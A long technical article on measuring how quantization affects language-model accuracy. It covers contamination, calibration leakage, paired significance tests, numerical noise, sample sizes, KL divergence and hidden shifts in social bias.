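At 8 bits, all three models kept at least 97% of their recall. At 4 bits, the 1B model lost 28% of its recall, while its perplexity rose only from 7.58 to 7.90. A round-to-nearest quantizer that Sasi wrote as a check gave the same pattern, with recall of 49.8% and perplexity of 8.32. If models lost memorized test answers at this rate, accuracy on the contaminated items in the invented example would fall from 90% to about 80%, and contamination would make quantization look more harmful than it is.

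But reciting a passage is much more fragile than choosing an option, because one wrong token among 32 counts as a complete failure. If errors were independent, a fall in per-token success from 99.4% to 98.4% would lower recall from 83.0% to 59.6%. Even the unquantized models failed on about a fifth of the passages they were supposed to have memorized, which suggests small differences in software or setup can break a recitation.

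Passage length also affects Sasi's main measure, selectivity, which is

log(share of recall kept) / log(old perplexity / new perplexity)

A selectivity above 1 means that recall fades faster than ability. The 1B model's selectivity at NF4 is 8.0. But the numerator accumulates errors over 32 tokens, while perplexity is an average per token. If errors were independent and their rate per token stayed the same, an eight-token target would give a selectivity of about 2, and a single token about 0.25. The measure therefore can't show by itself that rounding harms memorized text more than other text.

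On HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, the model only has to choose between given options, so its memory of an answer can fade a lot before it stops helping. Suppose the model has memorized the correct ending of the cast-iron pan item, so that the ending's log-probability is −2 instead of −29. If quantization lowers this to −8, the model might no longer be able to recite the ending, but it would still choose it easily because the best wrong ending scores −17.

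LAMBADA is closer to Sasi's test because the model must rank the exact missing word first. But it has to get only one word right, so errors have little chance to accumulate. If memorized answers are fragile on any of the four benchmarks, they are most likely to be fragile on LAMBADA.

The effect of model size is also unclear. Sasi concludes that larger models keep more of their memorized text after quantization, but the share kept was lowest in the middle-sized model, and 1 billion parameters is small by current standards.

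### Disturbed activations and changed answers

A method for detecting contamination rests on the claim that quantization disturbs memorized inputs more than others. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *RN-F*, run an input through a model and its 4-bit version and compare the activations in each layer. The residual for a layer is

r(x) = (1/d) · Σ |h(x) − ĥ(x)|

where h and ĥ are the original and quantized activations and the sum runs over the layer's d values. The method learns the usual size of the residuals from 512 clean examples and flags inputs with unusually large ones. On a 13-million-parameter language model, it classified 86% of inputs correctly.

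If this held for benchmark items in large models, contaminated items might lose more accuracy than clean ones. But the evidence is thin. The three models tested have between 1.2 million and 13 million parameters, and only one of them is a language model. The researchers repeated the memorized items 100 times in training, and the accuracy figure also covers inputs with planted triggers, which may be easier to detect.

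Le and colleagues' explanation also has a gap. They argue that rounding errors on ordinary inputs are symmetric and cancel out, but the residual is a sum of absolute values, which can't cancel. Even a large disturbance in the activations may not change an answer if the margin is wide.

Abbas and colleagues looked at changed outcomes directly. They gave the 520 harmful instructions of the safety test AdvBench to eight instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. For each instruction they calculated Min-K% Prob, the average log-probability of the least probable 20% of its tokens. A text the model has memorized should contain few very improbable tokens, so a high score is a sign of memorization.

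They then checked whether the score predicted which instructions would change outcome at 4 bits, from refusal to non-refusal or the reverse. They used the AUROC, which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen changed item above a randomly chosen unchanged one. A value of 0.5 means the score predicts no better than chance. The values ranged from 0.32 to 0.51, and none differed significantly from 0.5. The 0.32 came from TinyLlama, where only about 14 outcomes changed. For SmolLM2-1.7B, where about 146 changed, the value was 0.47.

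This is mild evidence against a strong link between memorization and changed outcomes. But a refusal isn't a memorized answer, and AdvBench as used here has no answer key for a model to learn. A second test, which checks whether a model assigns higher probability to the dataset's published order than to random orders, found no sign that any of the models had memorized AdvBench. If none of the items was memorized, the scores couldn't show how quantization affects memorized items. The same check on PIQA or HellaSwag, with models known to have seen some of the items, would be more informative.

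### Leakage that reaches only the quantized model

The cancellation argument fails completely when test-like data enters after the two versions separate. If such data raises the quantized model's score by g points and leaves the baseline alone, then

measured drop = true drop − g

If the true drop is three points, a gain of two points would make it look like one point, and a gain of four would make quantization look like an improvement.

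Contamination can enter the comparison through calibration data. Methods such as GPTQ use this data to decide which rounding errors matter most, so calibrating on text that resembles the test could preserve the calculations that the test depends on. The model doesn't learn answers from this text as it would in training, but it may still score better on the test than on other tasks.

How much this helps depends on the method. *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Quantized LLMs* (2024) compares calibration sets for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. These are its zero-shot scores on the reading test SQuAD after calibration on SQuAD itself or on one of three other question-answering sets:

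| Method | SQuAD | AdversarialQA | NewsQA | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 53.8 | 52.7 | 54.7 | 57.3 |
| GPTQ, 3-bit weights | 45.3 | 48.9 | 49.5 | 50.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 56.7 | 55.1 | 52.1 | 50.2 |
| AWQ, 3-bit weights | 48.3 | 38.0 | 44.5 | 40.3 |

With AWQ, calibrating on SQuAD gave the best score at both precisions, and at 3 bits it beat the other calibration sets by 4 to 10 points. With GPTQ, it was never the best, and at 3 bits it was the worst. Calibrating on test-like text therefore doesn't always raise the quantized model's score, but it can change the score by more than 4-bit rounding typically lowers it. A comparison between methods is fair only if they all use the same calibration text, and a general-purpose sample is the safer choice.

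Recovery training, which trains the quantized model further to repair its accuracy, carries more risk. If the training text includes PIQA's official training pairs, the quantized model gets training on the task that the baseline never had. Kocyigit and Yildirim also found that training on a benchmark's official training split could restore the advantage of models trained on the test items much earlier, and recovery training might do this for the quantized model alone. The remedy is to give the 16-bit model the same extra training and use the result as a second baseline. MLPerf's closed division avoids the problem by banning retraining.

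Tuning the quantization settings on a test, as Red Hat did with the older leaderboard tests, can also favour the quantized model. Choosing the settings on one set of tasks and reporting results on another prevents this.

### A test that would settle the matter

As of December 2026, no published study appears to measure the accuracy drop from quantization separately on contaminated and clean benchmark items. The Hubble models could already be used for such a study, because Wei and colleagues randomly chose how many copies of each benchmark item to insert into the training data. Items with different numbers of copies should therefore be about equally difficult, which removes the main weakness of comparisons based on searching for overlap.

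An evaluator could quantize a Hubble model and compare the accuracy drop on items with 0 copies in the training data to the drop on items with 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256. Repeating this on the twin model that never saw the inserted items would show whether any difference comes from the items themselves. The WinoGrande items were inserted either as sentences with the blank filled in or as multiple-choice questions with the answer, so the experiment could also show whether the form of exposure matters.

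The first step would be to confirm that the contaminated items have inflated scores before quantization. Training on five copies of a test set did not consistently inflate scores in Kocyigit and Yildirim's base models. If contamination did not inflate the baseline scores, equal drops after quantization are not evidence that its effect cancels out.

The experiment would also need many items. With 1,000 items in each group and 5% of answers changing, the difference between the two accuracy drops has a standard error of about one point, so a difference of less than about two points could easily be due to chance.

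*Memory Dial* (2026) describes a way to train models with an adjustable pressure to memorize, and reports that accuracy on unseen PIQA items stays stable as the pressure increases. Quantizing models trained at several settings would be another way to test whether stronger memories survive rounding better.

Hubble's largest training runs used 500 billion tokens, compared with about 15 trillion for Llama 3, so the results might not carry over to the models people actually quantize. For those models, nobody outside the developer can control what went into training. The alternative is to write new items after the training cutoff:

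1. Follow each benchmark's original recipe with new sources, such as recent novels for LAMBADA and recent how-to articles for HellaSwag.
2. Choose a model whose training ended before the new sources appeared, and calibrate its quantized version on text unrelated to either set of items.
3. Run both versions on the old and the new items, and compare the two drops.
4. Repeat the test on a model that has seen neither set, to check that the new items are as sensitive to rounding as the old ones.

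The last step matters because new items may be harder or have narrower margins. The Hubble models without inserted items could serve as this control, since Wei and colleagues removed matching documents from the training data.

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, show that collecting fresh text on a large scale is feasible. They tested 80 models on 7,000 samples from July 2026, covering fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. Their score is the compression rate,

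100 × (bits needed to encode the text) / (8 × length in bytes)

where the number of bits is the negative base-2 log-probability that the model gives to the text. A lower rate means better prediction. Running a model and its quantized version on such samples would show the damage on text that the model has never seen. It wouldn't show whether the model still picks the right option, so it can't replace new benchmark items.

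Tan and colleagues point out that a recent publication date doesn't guarantee that text is new. A new article can quote an old one, and a new program can contain copied code, so evaluators would still have to check the new items against older text.

If quantization lowers the model's score less on the old items than on the new ones, memorization is keeping the old score up and published drops understate the harm from quantization; if it lowers the old score more, they overstate it. Equal losses would support the cancellation argument for absolute drops, but relative drops would still be too small unless recalculated with the baseline score on the new items.

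## When a small drop is more than noise

Rounding LLaMA-7B's weights to 4 bits lowered its WinoGrande score by 1.5 points, or 19 of 1,267 questions. Another 1,267 similar questions would have given a somewhat different result, perhaps no drop at all. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a drop at least this large if quantization had done no harm.

### The error of a score and of a difference

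A benchmark score estimates how often a model would be right on all questions of that kind. If the items are independent, a score A (written as a fraction) on N items has a standard error of

SE = √(A × (1 − A) / N)

and will usually lie within two standard errors of the true value. At 70% on WinoGrande's 1,267 items, the standard error is 1.3 points. At 80% on HellaSwag's 10,042 items, it is 0.4 points.

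Papers often use standard errors to judge whether two models match. Babaoglu and colleagues, for example, write that their 4-bit and 5-bit models closely match separately quantized ones "within standard error". For Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits, the two five-task means differ by 1.0 point, slightly less than the reported error of about 1.05, but the gap on one task, ARC-Easy, is 2.8 points. The reported errors also look too large for a five-task mean. For Qwen2.5-3B at 5 bits, the error is 1.07 points, which is typical of a single task. If the five tasks are independent, the error of their mean is about half a point.

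A more basic problem is that these errors describe one score at a time. If two models answered separate sets of questions, the error of the difference would be

√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

A quantized model and its original answer the same questions, so if the questions happen to be easy, both scores rise and the difference stays much the same. The standard error formula for independent scores ignores this correlation, so it overestimates the error in the difference. For scores of 70.0% and 68.9% on WinoGrande, it gives 1.8 points, which would make the 1.1-point drop look like noise.

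### Counting losses and gains

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, solve this by comparing the two models item by item. They adapt a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It starts from a table of right and wrong answers, shown here for an invented WinoGrande result:

| | Quantized right | Quantized wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 842 | 45 |
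| Baseline wrong | 31 | 349 |

The baseline gets 842 + 45 items right and the quantized model gets 842 + 31. Subtracting one from the other removes the 842, and the 349 never counted towards either score. Only the 76 flips are left, 45 losses and 31 gains:

drop = (losses − gains) / N = 14 / 1,267 = 1.1 points

If the quantized model is just as accurate as the original on questions of this kind, losses and gains are equally likely. Each flip is then like a coin toss. With F flips, of which L are losses, the probability of getting at least L losses by luck is

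p = Σ C(F, k) / 2^F, summed over k from L to F

where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k flips out of F. With 10 flips and 8 losses, for example, p is (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024, or 5.5%. This is the exact one-sided McNemar test. It is exact because it uses the coin-toss probabilities themselves instead of an approximation, and one-sided because it looks only for losses. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

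The table also gives the correct standard error of the drop. With the flip rate f and the drop d as fractions, it is

√((f − d²) / N)

### The same drop on two benchmarks

For comparison, take a HellaSwag result with almost the same drop and flip rate, and suppose the original scored 80%:

| | WinoGrande | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,267 | 10,042 |
| Right to wrong | 45 | 357 |
| Wrong to right | 31 | 245 |
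| Flip rate | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Drop | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Standard error, wrongly assuming independence | 1.8 points | 0.57 points |
| Standard error from the flips | 0.69 points | 0.24 points |
| p, exact one-sided test | 0.068 | 0.000003 |

A drop this large would occur by chance about one time in 15 on WinoGrande and about three times in a million on HellaSwag.

Real results show the same effect of benchmark size. In tests by Dutta and colleagues, 4-bit GPTQ lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 7B chat by 0.87 points on WinoGrande and 0.40 points on HellaSwag. The published rates imply that 60 WinoGrande answers changed from right to wrong and 49 from wrong to right, which gives a p of 0.17. On HellaSwag the counts are 215 and 175, which gives a p of 0.024, so the smaller drop is stronger evidence of damage.

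The p-value also depends on the total number of flips. If the invented WinoGrande result had 20 losses and 6 gains, the drop would still be 14 items, but p would fall to 0.005, because a net loss of 14 is less likely to arise by chance from 26 flips than from 76.

### Detecting drops below one point

Kübler and colleagues tried the method on quantized versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters. They used the six tests of Open LLM Leaderboard V2, with 25,282 items in total. For the 70B model they left out MATH, where an answer-parsing problem gave even the original a score close to zero. Here are some of the results over all items:

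| Version | Accuracy change, points | Losses | Gains | Flip rate | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | Below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 8B, FP8 | +0.04 | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, FP8 cache | −0.79 | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.000017 |
| Llama 70B, W8A8 | −0.61 | 485 | 362 | 4.2% | 0.000013 |
| Llama 70B, FP8 cache | −0.29 | 453 | 395 | 4.2% | 0.025 |
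| Mistral Small, 4-bit weights | −0.87 | 1,454 | 1,235 | 10.6% | 0.000013 |

The "FP8 cache" versions keep their weights in 16 bits. They use 8-bit floating point for the attention calculation and for the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens.

The result for the 8B model with the FP8 cache would be hard to judge from the scores alone. Its accuracy fell on three tests, stayed the same on two and rose on one. Treating the two overall scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.44 points, so the drop of 0.79 points looks unremarkable. Calculating from the flips instead gives a standard error of 0.19 points and a p-value of 1.69 × 10⁻⁵. MATH and MMLU-Pro, two of the larger tests, account for 187 of the net loss of 199 items.

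Kübler and colleagues conclude that their tests can confidently detect drops as small as 0.3%. That claim rests on the 70B model with the FP8 cache, where the evidence is much weaker than for the other drops. Its p-value of 0.025 is not very surprising in a study that tests 13 compressed models.

### Combining several benchmarks

The p-values in the table come from a pooled test, which adds up the losses and gains from all benchmarks as if they were one large benchmark. This works best when the damage is spread evenly, because large benchmarks dominate the result. Of the 18,300 items in LAMBADA, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, 55% are from HellaSwag and 7% are from WinoGrande, so flips on HellaSwag could hide serious damage on WinoGrande.

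Kübler and colleagues therefore add two other tests. The max drop test calculates

z = (losses − gains) / √(losses + gains)

for each benchmark and keeps the largest value. It then simulates coin tosses for all the flips many times and counts how often the largest z is at least as high. This is the best of the three when only one benchmark suffers. Fisher's method runs the exact test on each of T benchmarks and combines the p-values into

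χ² = −2 × Σ ln(pᵢ)

which follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom if there is no damage. In simulations, its ability to detect damage fell between the other two.

A model is flagged if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05. Using all three catches more kinds of damage than using one, but it can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%. The rate was lower in simulations. The 70B model with the FP8 cache is flagged by two of the tests but not by Fisher's method, which gives a p-value of 0.076.

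### Objections to fixed thresholds

Dutta and colleagues described accuracy changes of 0 to 2% as negligible. Kübler and colleagues object that the 2% limit is arbitrary because it ignores sampling error. All six versions in the table changed by less than two points, yet five had significant losses.

These results also count against using the flip rate as a sign of damage. The FP8 and FP8-cache versions of the 8B model have nearly the same flip rate, 8.7% and 9.0%, but losses and gains balance in the FP8 version, while losses clearly outnumber gains in the FP8-cache version. A rule that flags any model with more than 5% flips would flag both and miss the damaged 70B versions.

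Their third objection is that answers flip even without quantization. They reran the unquantized 8B model with the same command, then with different software, on one graphics processor instead of eight, and on an older type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers flipped in each rerun, and accuracy never fell.

### Where the noise comes from

The order in which a computer adds floating-point numbers can change the result, because the computer rounds after each step. In the bf16 format, for instance, neighbouring values just above 256 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Chips often use 32-bit numbers for long sums, which makes these errors much smaller, but they still round many intermediate results to 16 bits.

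The order of addition can depend on the processor, the software and the number of requests that a server handles together. It can also change when a server restarts. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a bug report about software that times several ways of doing a calculation at startup and uses the fastest, so two identical servers may end up using different methods. In one of their tests, a server gave identical results when they repeated the same requests, but a fresh server with the same settings gave option scores that differed by up to 0.94.

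As with quantization, these small differences mostly affect near-ties, and long written answers are the most likely to change. When Kübler and colleagues repeated the same command, 328 of the 331 flips were on MATH, where the model writes out solutions, three were on the instruction-following test IFEval, and none were on the four multiple-choice tests. But changing the number or type of processors flipped 0.5% to 2.2% of answers on those four tests.

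Dutta and colleagues found that 0.3% to 0.6% of answers flipped under 8-bit GPTQ on the usual four benchmarks. Without a control run, we cannot tell how many of those flips come from the rounded weights and how many from the different code that runs them.

Blagojevich and Sunderland ran such controls on two models that choose between fixed options. These are the numbers of changed decisions out of 2,400:

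| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp restarted, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| vLLM server restarted, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| vLLM server restarted, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 20 | 22 |
| Different software, 16-bit | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size 8 instead of 1, 16-bit | 8 | 15 |
| 16-bit to 8-bit integers (Q8_0) | 21 | 25 |
| 16-bit to FP8 | 51 | 39 |
| 16-bit to 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 139 | 84 |
| 16-bit to 4-bit (NVFP4) | 139 | 136 |

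Quantizing to 4 bits clearly changes more decisions than any of the controls. The mildest 8-bit format does not clearly exceed the controls, since restarting a 4-bit server changes almost as many decisions. Blagojevich and Sunderland predicted that FP8 would also stay within the noise of a restart, but it changed far more decisions.

Higher precision can remove most of this noise. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) ran Laya, a 421-million-parameter decision model, with 32-bit numbers. Changing the batch size and the order of the questions altered none of its 2,294 decisions. Switching to bf16 altered 21, and rounding the weights to 4 bits altered 253. Khan and Tiwari call the count of zero a lower bound because all the runs used the same processor and software.

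Of the 21 decisions that changed in bf16, 18 were among the 800 questions from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, a kind of question that Laya had not been trained on. Its typical margin on these questions was much smaller than on familiar ones. The amount of noise therefore depends on the questions as well as the hardware.

Numerical noise should be no more likely to cause losses than gains, so the McNemar test still works. But the extra flips make a real drop harder to detect. Using the same software, hardware and batch size for both models reduces these flips, and running the baseline twice shows how many remain.

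Quantization results can also vary from run to run. Babaoglu and colleagues quantized Mistral 7B three times with AQLM. Its perplexity on C4 averaged 7.93 at 5 bits (standard deviation 0.62) and 7.73 at 4 bits (standard deviation 0.01). The 5-bit average is worse only because the runs differed so much. A McNemar test on one of those quantized models would show whether that model lost accuracy, but not whether the method usually causes a loss.

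### How many items a test needs

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculates how many items a benchmark needs to detect a given difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a true drop d with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number is about

N = 7.85 × (f − d²) / d²

A drop of 1.1 points with 6% flips needs about 3,900 items, three times as many as WinoGrande has. Turning the formula around gives the smallest drop that each of the usual benchmarks can reliably detect:

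| Benchmark | Items | With 1% flips | With 6% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 0.8 points | 1.9 points |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| LAMBADA | 5,153 | 0.4 points | 1.0 points |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |

Comparing models item by item reduces the number of test items needed. Kotawala compared every pair of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and GSM8K. The formula for independent scores required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired test. The reduction should be larger for a model and its quantized copy, which agree more often than two different models do. In the invented examples above, it is a factor of about seven on WinoGrande and five on HellaSwag.

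General-purpose calculators can give the wrong number of test items. Kotawala found that with three of five common formulas and tools, an apparently natural correction for paired data gives only half the items needed. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3 between the models' results, this correction gives 515 items, while the correct formula gives 1,028.

Another way to save time is to drop items that are unlikely to flip, since items that don't flip add nothing to the test. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness in its answers, then removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed almost half the questions but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the FP8 cache.

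These calculations assume that the items are independent. WinoGrande's twin sentences may not be, because a model that misreads one may misread the other. Kotawala shows how much dependence can matter, using the ten best models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard. Two of them differed by 6.6 points, a gap that about 430 independent questions would have been enough to detect. But the gap was concentrated in certain subjects, and correcting for this raised the estimate to about 13,600 questions, more than the 12,032 in the test.

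Repeated answers to the same question are not independent, and the AIME contest has only 30 problems, however many times a model attempts each one. For each problem, Kübler and colleagues therefore average each model's results and take the difference between the two averages. They then randomly reverse the signs of these differences many times and count how often the mean drop is at least as large as the observed one.

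### Many methods and many tasks

A paper that compares five quantization methods on four benchmarks makes 20 comparisons with the baseline. If none of the methods did any harm and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

One of the drops reported by Kübler and colleagues is probably luck. By their rule, Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations counts as degraded because the max drop test gives a p-value of 0.014, although the pooled test gives 0.21. The largest drop is on the science test GPQA, with 17 losses and 4 gains, but the original model scored only 28.6% there and guessing gives 25%. The 4-bit version should be worse, yet it had a smaller net loss on the same test, with 49 losses and 42 gains.

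The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, p must be below 0.0025. The p-value for the invented HellaSwag drop would still be well below that. The correction also means that tests need more items. Kotawala calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons requires 2.11 times as many. Researchers have to decide which comparisons to count before they see the results, because otherwise they could weaken the correction by counting fewer.

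The same problem affects claims that a method is the best. If five methods are equally good, one of them will still have the highest score, and that score will probably be a little too high. Testing the winner on new items removes this bias.

### When a drop is not significant

The invented WinoGrande drop has a p-value of 0.068, so it is not significant at the 5% level, but the quantized model may still be worse than the original. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the drop plus or minus two standard errors, runs from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 2.5 points. The benchmark has too few items to distinguish a small gain from a loss of that size.

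The significance threshold has no special meaning. In Kotawala's example, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B differ by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, and the p-value is 0.054 under the exact two-sided test but 0.049 under a common approximation. Kübler and colleagues warn that a model that barely passes their test may still have lost some accuracy, and they report standard errors so that readers can judge how much.

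Showing that two models are practically equivalent requires a different test. The evaluator first decides how large a drop would be acceptable, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the upper limit is

drop + 1.645 × standard error

Suppose a loss of up to two points is acceptable. The HellaSwag model passes because the upper limit on its true loss is 1.5 points, even though its drop is highly significant. The WinoGrande model's drop is not significant, but the model fails because the upper limit is 2.2 points.

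For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.3 points on the loss from FP8 on the leaderboard tests, which is good evidence that FP8 does little harm to accuracy there. For Llama 3.3 70B, an FP8 variant that computes its activation scales at inference time lost 0.20 points (p = 0.063), with an upper limit of 0.4. A small loss is more likely than none here, and calling the result "not significant" would hide that.

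A rule such as 99% recovery also sets an acceptable drop, but people usually apply it to the observed score and ignore sampling error. For a model that scores 70% on WinoGrande, the rule allows a drop of 0.7 points, about one standard error in the invented example. With 6% flips, a quantized model whose true accuracy had not dropped would fail the rule about 15% of the time.

Showing that a drop is very small takes many items. If quantization flips 6% of the answers but doesn't change overall accuracy, an evaluator needs about 3,700 items for an 80% chance of ruling out a one-point loss. Ruling out a half-point loss takes about 14,800, which is more than HellaSwag has.

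## Whether changed answers mean a worse model

Suppose a quantized model keeps its accuracy but changes 5% of its answers. Kübler and colleagues would find no damage, because they would ask only whether more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Dutta and colleagues would object that users are no longer getting the model they tested.

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, take the second view and prove how little equal accuracy guarantees. If both versions have accuracy a, the share of questions that both get right can lie anywhere between

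max(0, 2a − 1) and a

If both versions score 60%, they might share all of their right answers or only a third of them. In the second case, 80% of the items would flip between right and wrong.

Real quantized models are far from that limit, and the paper's measurements are hard to use. Perplexity rises by about a quarter at 8 bits in all four models, but llama.cpp's documentation lists a rise of 0.04% for Llama 3 8B, so the original and quantized models probably ran in different setups. Rababah and colleagues also report that both versions answered 68.2% of questions correctly and conclude that the other 31.8% flipped, but that 31.8% includes questions both versions got wrong. The flip rate calculated from their accuracy figures is 15.4%.

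### KL divergence and benchmark scores

A popular model can have hundreds of quantized versions. Running benchmarks on all of them takes too long, so many people compare KL divergences instead, assuming that the version closest to the original is the best. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption.

They collected 28 versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a model specialized in code. The files came from several publishers and used about 2 to 10 bits per weight. They tested each version on programming, instruction following, tool use and mathematics, and averaged the results into an overall score. The average included MMLU for Devstral but not for Qwen, because even the original Qwen model often did not follow the required answer format.

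They then calculated the rank correlation between KL divergence and overall score. The correlation would be −1 if the version with the lower KL divergence always scored higher, and 0 if the two rankings were unrelated.

| Versions compared | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Devstral-Small-2-24B |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 (28 versions) | −0.86 (41 versions) |
| Near the baseline | 0.00 (17 versions) | −0.24 (16 versions) |
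| Further away | −0.80 (11 versions) | −0.94 (25 versions) |

Among versions near the baseline (a KL of at most 0.064 for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral), neither correlation differs significantly from zero. The strong correlation over all versions comes mainly from badly damaged ones, such as a 1.88-bit Devstral with a KL of 3.5 and a score of 8.9%. Thirteen other distance measures, including perplexity and the share of unchanged top tokens, showed the same pattern.

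### The number of flips and their direction

Nikolić and colleagues explain the result by splitting a score change into two parts. On a test with N items, let g be the number of gains and l the number of losses. The number of flips is V = g + l, and the share of flips that are gains is f = g / V. The quantized model gets g − l more items right than the original. Since g = fV and l = (1 − f)V,

g − l = fV − (1 − f)V = V × (2f − 1)

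and therefore

quantized score = original score + V × (2f − 1) / N

V limits the size of the change in score, and f determines its direction. When f = 0.5, the score stays the same no matter how many answers flip. The formula is exact when every item has equal weight and is scored as either right or wrong.

Here are three invented versions of a model that gets 700 of 1,000 items right:

| Version | Flips | Gains | Losses | f | Score |
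|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 44 | 36 | 0.55 | 70.8% |
| B | 80 | 28 | 52 | 0.35 | 67.6% |
| C | 30 | 6 | 24 | 0.20 | 68.2% |

A and B have moved equally far from the original, but their scores differ by 3.2 points. C has far fewer flips than A and still scores lower. A's small gain is not evidence that it beats the original, because with 80 flips f has a standard error of about 0.06, so 0.55 is within one standard error of 0.5. McNemar's test checks whether f differs from 0.5.

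Near the baseline, KL divergence had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of flips for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. Its correlations with f were −0.14 and −0.41, and neither was significant. Across all versions, the correlations with f were −0.70 and −0.86. Large rounding errors change well-supported answers as well as near-ties.

The link between distance and harm may also depend on the task. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that one changed step can ruin a mathematical solution, whereas many different programs can solve the same problem.

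In an example from Felicio, two pruned copies of Gemma 3 4B had the same KL divergence on GSM8K text and nearly the same share of changed decisions, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

### How strong the evidence is

The cut-offs for "near the baseline" are partly circular, because Nikolić and colleagues chose them so that the correlation within them would not be significant. They therefore repeated the analysis on all versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score, and found similar correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. When they also included versions that lost up to 2.5%, the correlations strengthened to −0.55 and −0.47, both significant.

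The samples are also small. The 95% intervals for the near-baseline correlations run from −0.53 to +0.54 for Qwen and from −0.63 to +0.33 for Devstral, so the analysis could have missed a moderate correlation.

Benchmark scores may be no better at ranking these versions. The 17 Qwen versions all score between 70.7% and 73.1%. Two 6-bit Devstral files from different publishers have the same size and the same KL, 0.0027, but score 71.1% and 69.7%. If much of that gap is noise, no measure could predict it. The near-baseline versions may be about equally good.

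The researchers also have a commercial interest in the question. All four belong to ByteShape, a company that uses its own method to make and publish quantized models, such as *Qwen-Image-2512 GGUF (ShapeLearn Quantized)*. Ten of the 28 Qwen versions and eight of the 41 Devstral versions are ByteShape's. Its 4.15-bit Qwen has the highest score of all 28 but only the sixteenth-lowest KL, so it looks much better when buyers compare scores than when they compare KL. Without ByteShape's two near-baseline files, the Qwen correlation would be about −0.3, which is still not significant for 15 versions. None of the near-baseline Devstral files is ByteShape's, so the Devstral result doesn't depend on the company's products.

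A second group found a clearer relation near the baseline. Helcig and colleagues report that accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as KL grows:

recovery ≈ 1 − α × KL

where α depends on the model. In their controlled experiments, they added increasing amounts of random noise to each model's weights, so the versions differed mainly in the amount of damage. Files from different publishers also differ in the kind of damage, which could hide such a trend.

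Recovery also falls only slowly as KL rises. A 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B with a KL of 0.017 had a recovery of 97.9%, which makes α about 1.2. At that rate, two versions with KLs of 0.005 and 0.010 would differ by 0.6% in recovery, too little for most benchmarks to detect. For Llama 3.3 70B, the QTIP version had a higher KL than the YAQA version (0.024 versus 0.015) but also a slightly higher recovery.

Very small KL values are also easy to miscalculate. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) examines the standard KL function in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. For two 8-bit versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the function understated the mean KL by 19.0% and 4.4%. It also returned negative values for 30% and 12% of the tokens, although KL can't be negative. Errors of that size could reverse the ranking of two good versions.

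McLeod (2026), *measuring model quantisation quality with kl divergence*, gives typical KL divergence values of 0.001 to 0.005 for well-made 6-bit models and 0.01 to 0.05 for 4-bit ones. He treats these bands as "ranking aids, not quality verdicts". Near the baseline, they are more useful for ranking models by closeness to the original than by quality.

### Opposite shifts behind one total

An unchanged score doesn't settle whether a model is as good for everyone who uses it. The change on a whole test is a weighted average of the changes in its parts:

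total change = Σ (items in group / all items) × (change in group)

Suppose a test has 500 questions about each of two groups of people, and 40 answers flip in each set. In the first set, 30 flips are gains and 10 are losses, so accuracy rises by 4 points. In the second, 10 are gains and 30 are losses, so accuracy falls by 4 points. Overall accuracy doesn't change and f is 0.5, but the model has become worse on questions about the second group.

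In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) made five quantized versions of each of 10 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and compared the answers on 13 datasets about social bias. On one dataset of conversations, up to 21% of responses changed between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the overall bias score. On two multiple-choice datasets, 13% to 14% of answers changed in this way.

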